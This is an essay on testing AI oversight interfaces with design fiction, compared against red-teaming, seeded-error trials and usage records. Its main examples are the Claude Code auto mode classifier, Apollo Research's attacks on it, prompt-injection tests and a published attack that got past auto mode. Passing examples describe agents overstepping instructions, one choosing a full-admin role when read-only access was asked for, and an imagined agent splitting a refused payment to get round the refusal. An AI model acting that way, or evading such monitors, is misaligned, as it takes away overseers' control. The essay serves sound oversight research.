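# Using design fiction to test AI oversight interfaces before deployment

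## Oversight interfaces, red-teaming and design fiction

An oversight interface is whatever a person sees and uses to supervise an AI system, such as a permission prompt, a log of the system's actions or a stop button. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and stopping the system's mistakes or misconduct. Developers commonly look for weaknesses through red-teaming, in which they attack the system as an adversary would. Design fiction is another way to look for them. Its practitioners make artefacts from an imagined future, such as the screen an accounts clerk might face on an ordinary workday in 2029, and show them to people in order to examine that future. Showing people both the screen and the working day around it may help them notice ways supervision could fail while the design is still easy to change.

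### What an overseer sees and does

Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself as well as answering questions) to pay its suppliers, and assigns an accounts clerk to oversee it.

The simplest arrangement is the approval prompt, a request that the overseer allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. For example, a clerk might see a request to pay £4,180 to a catering firm, with the invoice attached, and click to allow or refuse it. Although the clerk formally has full control over every payment, eighty such requests a day, nearly all of them in order, can cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with approving many similar requests.

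In a plan review, the clerk makes the decision before the work begins. On Monday the agent lists what it intends to do that week (match invoices to orders, chase three missing receipts, pay everything due by Friday), and the clerk strikes out or amends steps. One decision then covers many actions, some of them only loosely described. For example, "everything due by Friday" could include an invoice that arrives on Wednesday.

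An action log records what the agent has already done. For example, the agent might change a supplier's bank details at 14:02 and send that supplier £9,300 at 14:03. A clerk who reads the log at 17:00 may still recover the money, but can't prevent the payment.

Under exception review, an automated check passes most actions, and the overseer sees only those it stopped or flagged. If the check passes any payment below £5,000 to a known supplier, the clerk may see four boxes instead of eighty, but will not see a forged invoice for £4,900 in a known supplier's name. Finally, a stop control halts the agent. A clerk who presses it halfway through a batch of forty payments needs to know at once which ones have already been sent.

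Article 14 of the EU's AI Act bears directly on such screens. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

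The duty does not apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, and this covers most of Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 14. AI embedded in a product has until 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply. Until then, a company has to rely on the Article's general wording and its own judgement of what effective oversight looks like on a screen. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but it is much harder to establish whether the clerk would press it on a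 day when stopping the agent means that forty suppliers go unpaid.

### What red-teaming attacks

In red-teaming, people or programs act as a system's adversary and try to make it fail. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. In AI, the usual target is the model and its safeguards. A red team writes requests meant to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, or hides a command in a web page or e-mail for an agent to read and obey. Against the payments agent, a red team might submit an invoice with an instruction in small print to replace a supplier's account number. The attack works if the money goes to the wrong account, and the team can repeat it a thousand times to measure how often it succeeds.

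Such a test usually leaves out the clerk. Some red teams also attack the oversight, and a seeded-error trial measures the overseer directly by planting known bad actions in their work and counting how many they catch. Both methods need a working system, and the seeded-error trial also needs someone to think of the errors beforehand. Design fiction is arguably most useful earlier, when the interface is still a proposal and nobody has listed the ways a tired or hurried person might misuse it.

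### Where design fiction comes from

The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling used the term "design fiction" in print in 2005, in the book *Shaping Things*, to describe writing that resembles science fiction but "makes more sense on the page". It is less clear who invented the term. *A Thesis About Design Fiction* (Lindley, 2018) points out that Sterling has credited the designer Julian Bleecker. Sterling's best-known definition comes from a Slate interview, *Bruce Sterling on Design Fictions* (2012): "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". Sterling also said that design fiction is a kind of design, not a kind of fiction, and that it "tells worlds rather than stories". One of Sterling's examples was the tablet in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which viewers see a character using and can imagine wanting.

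The word "diegetic" comes from film studies, where the diegesis is the world inside a film. A radio playing in a character's kitchen belongs to the diegesis, but an orchestral score over a battle does not, because the characters can't hear it. In *The Future Is Now*, David Kirby (2010) coined "diegetic prototype" for a technology that exists only in a film's world, where it works properly and the characters treat it as an everyday thing.

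Kirby's cases show that the technique was originally used to win support for new technologies. Robert Jarvik designed an artificial heart for the film *Threshold*, released in 1981, before surgeons implanted one of his hearts in a living patient in December 1982. In the film the heart whirs reassuringly, blood flows through it, and the patient walks out of hospital. Kirby argues that the film showed a nervous public that the device was necessary, that it could work, and that a person who received one would still be normal. For *Minority Report*, the engineer John Underkoffler devised a computer controlled by hand movements. He worked out an entire gestural language, with training videos and a dictionary, although only a small part of it appears on screen. Companies then offered to pay him for a real version of the computer, and the resulting firm won a contract with the defence company Raytheon.

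These were promotional objects, and Kirby says that the people who build them avoid scenes that would undermine the technology or make it look risky. Even the one flaw that Underkoffler put into *Minority Report* helped promote the technology. When the hero reaches out to shake hands, the computer interprets the movement as a command and sweeps all the data into a corner of the screen. Underkoffler wanted this error because it made the computer seem more believable and, if anything, too responsive. Someone testing an oversight interface would treat the same scene as a finding, since a system that mistakes a handshake for an instruction could also approve something that nobody had decided to approve. Adapting Kirby's idea to oversight therefore means including the scenes that promoters avoid.

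Bleecker's 2009 essay had already moved in that direction. Bleecker knew Kirby and drew on the idea of the diegetic prototype before Kirby's article appeared. The essay began as a response to a paper by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who had read science fiction alongside research on ubiquitous computing (computers built into everyday surroundings), and grew into a self-published 97-page document. In the post that introduced it, Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009), Bleecker described the practice as "making things that tell stories" and said it was meant to clarify how people live, how they use technology and what follows from that use. Bleecker disliked futures in which everything is just faster, smaller and cheaper. That view is more useful for oversight, because the clerk will probably still have an old invoicing system and a colleague on leave.

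Ten years after *Shaping Things*, Lindley and Paul Coulton reworked Sterling's sentence into a three-part definition in *Back to the Future*. A design fiction (1) creates a story world, (2) prototypes something within that world, and (3) does so to create a space for discussion. A story world is the setting, rules, institutions and people that the prototype presupposes. In the payments example, it might be a company in 2029 that has cut its accounts team from nine people to one and judges that person by how quickly suppliers are paid. The prototype is the clerk's screen, and the space for discussion might be an afternoon in which working clerks go through that screen and argue about what they would do.

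Lindley and Coulton also proposed three questions to ask of any design fiction: what media build its world, what prototypes it introduces, and how those prototypes affect people and their environment. The third question matters most for judging an oversight exercise, because the exercise tests how an interface affects the overseer, and a polished mockup alone doesn't show that. Calling an exercise "design fiction" guarantees little, since the term's meaning is unsettled. Blythe and Encinas, who trace the practice back to Italian radical design of the 1960s, note several competing definitions, and Lindley's thesis describes a field whose members have yet to agree on what it is.

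### How a diegetic prototype differs from its neighbours

Kirby observes that physical prototypes take time and cost money, and that a diegetic prototype avoids both constraints because it only has to work inside the story. But a fictional agent does only what its makers thought of, which matters more for testing than it did for Hollywood. A working payments agent can surprise the people who built it, for example by splitting a refused payment into two smaller ones.

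A usability mock-up and a diegetic prototype may use the same drawing of an approval prompt but place it in different situations. In a usability test, the researcher asks a participant to refuse a payment and watches whether they find the button, which helps designers learn whether a person can refuse. In a design fiction, the same prompt might be the clerk's 62nd of the morning. The supplier is on the phone, and last week the manager criticized the clerk for refusing a legitimate invoice. These details are meant to bring out reasons why someone who can refuse might not.

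The line between a diegetic prototype and a written scenario is less sharp. *User requirements for the design of smart homes* describes design fictions as less task-oriented and wider in scope than ordinary user scenarios. Its own design fictions were four written stories about a day in the life of fictional residents, so the two cannot be separated by medium. Lindley and Coulton (2016) note in *Peer review and design fiction* that fictional elements are common in established methods, such as storyboards and "Wizard-of-Oz" prototypes, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. In practice, a prototype requires the designer to decide more than a scenario does. A scenario can contain the sentence "the clerk reviews the alert and escalates it". To prototype the alert, the designer has to write its wording, choose what it leaves out and label its buttons, and may then find that it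 gives the clerk no grounds for escalating anything.

### Game of Drones

*Game of drones* (2015), by Lindley and Coulton, is a design fiction that includes an oversight job. Written as a short work-in-progress research paper, it describes a fictional trial in a small British city where retired members of the police and armed services remotely pilot drones to enforce the rules on parking and dog fouling. The pilots score points for recording activity and catching offenders. According to the abstract, they enjoy the work and feel that they are serving their community.

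*Design Fiction*, by Coulton and Lindley, later explained how the two researchers built the world around the paper. They flew a real drone and laid a game-like interface over the footage to make a video. They designed a charging station that fits on a lamp post, drew a map of the city with patrol zones, and made warning signs in the official typeface of British road signs. Existing law barred drones from flying within 50 metres of people, buildings or vehicles, so they wrote a replacement law that let holders of a "Drone Pilot Proficiency Certificate" fly by camera within set limits.

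In the video, computer vision marks possible offences on the pilot's screen, and the pilot confirms or rejects each mark before it leads to any action, much as the clerk answers an approval prompt. In one shot, the software flags the drone's own shadow as dog mess, and the pilot rejects the mark.

Together, that scene and the scoring system show that pilots have an incentive to confirm what the machine suggests, because they earn points by catching people. In the thesis, Lindley asks whether overzealous pilots would forget about reasoned judgement in pursuit of a higher score, and whether money would make this worse. Testing the accuracy of the vision software would not reveal this problem, because it comes from the pilots' incentives.

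Before testers can use this worry, they need to turn it from a question into a failure hypothesis, a claim that a test could refute. For example, they could hypothesize that pilots who earn points for each confirmed offence will accept more false flags than pilots who earn none. The fictional trial offers no evidence either way, because its pilots and results are invented.

Making the film also revealed several issues before any audience saw it. Batteries would last about twenty minutes, so a pilot who worked without a break would need several drones in rotation. Fog and strong wind would ground them all. While filming, Lindley parked illegally, and a real parking attendant began to log the car. The attendant asked whether the drones would lead to job losses, then agreed not to issue a ticket if Lindley left within five minutes. Lindley concluded that being able to negotiate with an enforcer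 can prevent absurd penalties. It is hard to see how a driver could negotiate with a pilot watching through a drone.

In the video's most dramatic moment, a furious driver shouts at a drone, and the pilot starts an audio recording as possible evidence. Lindley concedes that the drone's height and rotor noise would make such a recording useless. The scene has some value as a reminder that people will get angry at these machines, but it also illustrates narrative selection bias. Stories tend to feature failures that are dramatic rather than those that are likely or serious, such as a tired pilot confirming a false flag at the end of a long shift.

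Lindley and Coulton deliberately disclosed that *Game of Drones* was design fiction only in its conclusion and keywords, because they wanted to find out whether reviewers would believe it. Two of the three reviewers apparently did, despite the disclosure. According to a *PNAS* feature quoted in Bownds (2020), *"Design fiction" skirts reality to provoke discussion and debate*, the researchers also waited until the end of their talk at the conference in London that October to reveal the truth, and the paper and video set off a lively discussion of the ethics and regulation of drones. Three years earlier, Sterling had told Slate that trying to convince people that a non-existent thing exists is fraud, not design fiction. *Game of Drones* meets that standard because the disclosure is in the text, though a reader who stopped at the abstract would have found it only among the keywords. Lindley's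 thesis leaves open whether invented research belongs in real academic venues.

Coulton and Lindley took the reviewers' belief as a sign that the drone system was plausible and even seemed feasible. That belief is weak evidence of feasibility, because there were only three reviewers and the paper closely imitated the conventions of their field. Their reaction is fair evidence that the story world was convincing, but it doesn't indicate whether a retired police officer, forty minutes into a shift and a few points behind a rival, would have rejected the shadow.

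## What red-teaming and controlled trials already measure

An experiment can test whether an overseer would reject a bad suggestion late in a session. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published results from such an experiment on Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, along with red-teaming results and records of how people use the product. Because these methods covered the same oversight arrangement, it is fairly easy to compare what each can detect. The comparison also sets a standard for design fiction, which should get no credit for finding a weakness that another test had already measured.

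### How Claude Code moved to exception review

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users who tired of the prompts could turn them off, but then they had no protection. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a middle option, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which a second AI model called a classifier decides whether a risky action may go ahead. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. Everything else goes through a fast filter that leans towards blocking, and any action it flags gets a slower second assessment. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

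Anthropic gives the example of one of its employees, who asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier blocked it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. This is a strong form of exception review, because the agent may settle many of the exceptions without involving the user. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

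Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In October the company extended the change to most of its other Claude apps. Within a few months, the oversight role of many people who had been answering approval prompts had changed. The evidence for the change to auto mode came from the tests below.

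### Attacks on the automated check

Anthropic first measured the classifier on its own. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Because the second sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a general request to tidy up some work isn't permission to overwrite its history.

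Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then spent two weeks inserting invented harmful actions into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the classifier would let through. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen auto mode, and Apollo tested it again with a set Anthropic had never seen. On this second set, the strengthened version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary work, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

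Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also lists, as one of the problems for developers, what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that runs for hours or days. The same problem arises with the accounts clerk who approved "everything due by Friday". Apollo's attacks could expose the problem, but they couldn't measure how often users misunderstand what they have authorised, because no user took part.

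A third set of tests concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running auto mode. Even with no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all the resistance came from the models rather than the classifier. Automated review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automated review.

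Running one scenario ten times also yields less information than running ten different scenarios. If none of 72 scenarios succeeds, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of cases) still allows a success rate of about 4% in further scenarios of the same kind, and it doesn't cover other kinds of attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these attacks closely, responded to the announcement by asking for more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a targeted attack that got past auto mode, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's attack succeeded in three or four runs out of five and wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so the two results are compatible.

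All of these tests measured software. In March, Anthropic had conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. To judge how much that mattered, the company needed to know how carefully people actually review actions.

### One dangerous command each

For a seeded-error trial with one error per person, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew it only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so an approval did no damage.

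The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
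| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company kept both safeguards and stopped any command that either one rejected, the number caught would rise from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. These testers would have been a poor backup for the check. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands looked more innocent to people as well.

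That calculation assumes that a person still sees every prompt. Under exception review, the same person might see only two prompts in an afternoon. They might read both properly, or they might have lost track of the work and approve them blindly. The trial compared people against the check but did not test the two working together. It therefore gives good reason to abandon constant approval prompts, but provides very little evidence of how well people perform under exception review.

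The testers' record also worsened with repetition. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain the testers' poor record, because they approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when each tester would see it. Testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts than testers who read them. If so, part of the decline occurred because quick approvers made up more of the group that reached 50 prompts.

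### What users do with prompts and plans

Records of real use are consistent with these findings. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. The trial shows what happens when the command is plainly dangerous.

The same users, who approve almost every command, reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also offers more to disagree with, and a user may reject one because they prefer another approach. Nobody planted a dangerous step in a plan, so the 39% can't be compared with the 13.6% as a measure of what people catch.

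Usage records also show that many people stop using permission prompts, which neither a trial nor an attack on the prompt would find. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. Improving the wording of a warning would not help these users, because they never see it.

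Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Unlike the trial, this comparison uses real work. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

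A central weakness of approval prompts is that people approve dangerous actions, and a controlled trial measured this without using fiction. Red-teaming by Apollo and Trajectory Labs did not measure it because they tested software without an overseer. A story about a clerk who approves a fraudulent payment after seventy honest ones might persuade a manager who had ignored the statistics, but it would not reveal a new failure. Someone who reports that a fiction found a problem "missed by red-teaming" has therefore shown only that one kind of test missed it, and also needs to check trials and usage records.

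### How far the trial's figure travels

The 13.6% comes from one session in a test environment. The testers had no colleagues to ask, no manager waiting for the work, and no stake in a project that a bad command could have ruined. These differences could bias the result in either direction. A developer protecting two years of work may read more carefully than a paid tester in a disposable environment, but a developer on a deadline may read less carefully than testers who knew someone was evaluating them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, who reported that their scrutiny varies with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The trial held these conditions more or less fixed, so it can't show how much each one matters.

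Other evidence suggests that the catch rate depends heavily on the set-up. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. Across about 409,000 decisions, players missed about a third of the threats, a much smaller share than Anthropic's testers missed. But the game mixes threats in with routine commands, and the aim is to spot them. Anthropic's testers saw a single, unexpected dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones, which is closer to what an overseer usually faces.

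*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a trial that complicates the case against approval prompts. In the trial, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

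Standing rules blocked the least overreach. The people who wrote them stopped 20.1 percentage points less of it than the people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review did. Judging by Yan's counts, there were 35 rule-writers and they stopped about 40% of the overreach, which would put per-action approval at roughly 60% and automated review at roughly 54%. Per-action approval therefore did at least as well as automated review here, whereas it did far worse in Anthropic's trial.

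The two results don't necessarily conflict. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts at most, hardly enough for a long decline in attention, and more than a third of the actions were bad. The tasks, such as e-mail and shopping, were also familiar, and the two trials used different automated reviewers. An accounts clerk falls between the two trials because the payments are familiar but the clerk sees a long run of nearly identical prompts. Neither catch rate should be used as a forecast for the payments agent.

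Yan's trial also helps explain why the rules failed. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This would have looked cautious to a designer who saw only the rules, but it returned most of the difficult decisions to participants later in the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, 133 did so because a person approved them at the time.

The agent in this trial followed a script, and Yan fixed in advance how each action would be handled. A seeded-error trial can therefore run before a working agent exists, as long as participants have a screen they can operate and someone has written the bad actions. This makes design fiction's early timing less of an advantage, but it can still be used before such a trial to work out which bad actions and working conditions are worth putting in the script.

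Some oversight failures involve no bad action by the agent, so they can't be measured by planting errors and counting how many people catch. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 professional analysts worked through a dataset with an AI agent and made a policy recommendation. At several points, two methods were equally defensible, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. Participants went with the agent's choice on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because the agent's choice was randomly assigned, the trial could measure this deference even though neither method was wrong.

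The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed their deference to the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer when asked to justify their choices. Design fiction sessions also rely on people's own accounts, by asking what they would do, and people may not accurately report how much they defer.

### Extending red-teaming to interfaces and organisations

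Proponents of red-teaming disagree about what it should include, and so about whether a red team should have found the weakness in approval prompts. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, treat imitating an adversary as its defining feature. They criticise AI red teams for concentrating on the model when real attackers go after the weakest part of the whole system. On this view, a red team testing the payments agent could target the clerk with a convincing forged invoice. It could also treat the agent as the adversary, since the paper lists AI systems that act against their developers' intentions among the risks. But there is no adversary to imitate when the agent makes an ordinary mistake and a tired clerk approves it.

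Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, reject that restriction. They regard red-teaming as a critical-thinking exercise for challenging a plan's assumptions and want it to cover a system from first proposal to retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. During design, it would ask how users might come to rely too much on the system and whether the proposed oversight is practical. Once the system is running, it would look for alert fatigue caused by false alarms. The team would include people from outside engineering and would examine incentives and organisational structure as well as software.

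A red team with this brief would ask whether one clerk can really check eighty payments a day, and whether judging the clerk by speed discourages refusals. It could ask this while the screen was still a sketch, so it could do much of what advocates of design fiction might claim for their method. A fiction would too easily raise issues missed by a team whose only job was to trick the model. A fairer comparison would give the red team the wider brief and the same amount of time.

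The wider version is still mostly a proposal. Majumdar and colleagues offer questions and recommendations, but no trial showing that teams who follow them find more failures. They also acknowledge that the approach would be hard to coordinate and that cybersecurity practices may not transfer to AI. A team told to question its assumptions about users may still not think of the supplier on the phone or the colleague on leave.

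Evaluators can create realistic test settings without design fiction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in a single evaluation called ARIA. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), Choong, Greene and colleagues suggest that AI often does worse in practice than in the laboratory partly because test scenarios are unrealistic. They asked experts in financial services how their organisations use AI, then used a language model and repeated human review to turn six of those uses into 107 detailed scenarios. A company could similarly interview its accounts staff about their work. The case for design fiction is stronger when the job doesn't exist yet, because there is nobody to interview.

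The table compares the main types of test by what each can show about an oversight arrangement and what must exist before the test can start.

| Type of test | Failures of the model or automated check | Failures of the overseer | Effects of workload, colleagues and incentives | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming of a model or check, as by Apollo Research | Yes, for the attacks tried | No | No | A working model or check |
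| Prompt-injection test | Yes, for the scenarios tried | No, unless a person takes part | No | A working agent |
| Seeded-error trial, as by Anthropic and Yan | Yes, if the check judges the same actions | Yes, as a catch rate | Only those built into the session | A usable screen and a list of bad actions |
| Randomised trial of influence, as by Herdağdelen and colleagues | No | Deference, even where no answer is wrong | Only those built into the session | An agent whose advice researchers can vary |
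| Usage records | What the check blocked, but not what it missed | Approval rates and abandoned prompts, but not which approvals were mistakes | Changes over time, usually without their causes | A product in use |
| Review of flagged sessions | Harm that the check let through | Harm that a person approved | Little, unless reviewers also know the working conditions | A product in use and a way of flagging sessions |
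| Field testing | Failures that happen to occur | Mistakes that someone later identifies | Yes, for as long as the test lasts | A system ready for real users |
| Wider red-teaming, as proposed by Majumdar and colleagues | Possible failures, and actual ones once there is something to attack | Possible failures, without a rate | Possible effects, without a measurement | A proposal or sketch |

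## Oversight failures that depend on time, workload and organisation

Each of Anthropic's 1,053 testers supervised an agent for a single session. A person can get tired in that time, but it is too short for them to lose a skill or learn that their manager dislikes refusals. Other researchers have studied overseers in more detail, in one case for a whole teaching term. Their results can be used to sort oversight failures by the conditions they require. Some failures that seem to come from long experience appear within an hour, while others require months of work or a real employer.

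### Checking the wrong thing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without proper checks. Several had realised their mistake only afterwards, for example when an article cited by the AI turned out not to exist. The team then ran a controlled study in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in another two it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two it contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic check let through. The instructions had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

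Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%), although in 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the compulsory check. These extra checks were often too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should come to zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not.

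In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they misread it, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A clerk could make a similar mistake by confirming that the amount matches the invoice and that the supplier is on the approved list, when only the account number is wrong.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that they hadn't at four or five out of five. Time was a better guide to success, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The team also tracked participants' eyes with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch, but none of these measures reliably separated success from failure. Overall, successful tasks involved fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) per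 minute, but the pattern reversed among people who fixed one defect and missed the other. On these results, a company would have little reason to buy sensors marketed for detecting inattentive overseers.

The study also provides weak evidence that vigilance may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. These results justify a larger trial, but they are too weak to guide decisions about how often to remind overseers of past mistakes.

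Success rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap. Repeatedly planting errors in a real workplace will raise the same difficulty, because overseers who learn that errors are being planted may become more careful than they otherwise would.

### Clearer screens and narrower attention

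A natural response to such results is to improve the screen. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this in three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising an agent that works in a web browser. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Participants also found the long record of the agent's steps tiring to read, especially when they returned to it after doing something else.

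The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written answer linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, and only two tasks per display had wrong answers, so differences between the tasks may explain the ranking. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, which is more informative than the ranking.

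For the third study, the team built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. A company that judged this interface by users' speed or confidence would have thought it much safer than it was.

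An agent can also narrow what its overseer looks at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to complete 16 web tasks, half on their own and half by supervising OpenAI's browser agent, Operator. Each website contained a dark pattern, a design that tricks or pressures users, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. To supervise, participants watched a recording of the agent, letting it play to approve its actions or skipping the task to reject them.

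According to the paper's results table, when supervising, people avoided the trick more often on ten of the 16 websites, equally often on four and less often on two, although the paper's text reports 14 improvements. The share of people who avoided the pre-ticked box rose from 33% to 80%. On a website that misled people into thinking they had to register, the share who avoided the trick fell from 40% to 25%. Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so small differences mean little.

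Much of the improvement may be due to Operator. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it fell for none of the 16 tricks, although on five websites it avoided the trick by stopping to ask the user. With people supervising, those five websites had the lowest avoidance rates, and on three of them at least half the supervisors fell for the trick. Yan's rule-writers had similar trouble with the decisions that came back to them.

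Supervisors also paid less attention to the rest of the page. One said of the products the agent hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones." The payments clerk might similarly examine the invoice the agent has opened and never see the duplicate below it.

### What changes over weeks and months

The failures described so far all appeared within a single session. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months to look for effects that take longer to appear. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. A researcher sat in on 12 weekly meetings, and the team ran two workshops and collected four rounds of questionnaires.

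The tutors found the work repetitive and mentioned it less and less in their meetings over the term. In the first workshop, their biggest concern was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. It had none for most of the term, because the lecturer wanted to assess its quality before exposing students to changes based on it. The team used it to revise the assistant's instructions only once, in week nine. The tutors also had no agreed standard for good behaviour. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another.

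In week nine the team also improved the tutors' interface, letting tutors choose which conversations to review, share them with colleagues and receive comments on their own feedback. Tutors liked the first two features best, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, but they still doubted that their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss one, but somebody in the organisation has to set it.

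Not all of these findings required three months. Tutors complained about the unclear goal in the first weekly meeting after the task began. They lost interest later, because early on they seemed to see some point in improving the assistant. An afternoon's exercise might therefore find the unclear goal but miss the loss of interest. For safety, it also matters whether tutors became worse at the job as they grew bored with it, but this is unclear because nobody counted the errors they missed.

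In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. People may underreport such habits. But checking a reliable tool less often can be reasonable, and the survey can't show whether these people let more harmful actions through.

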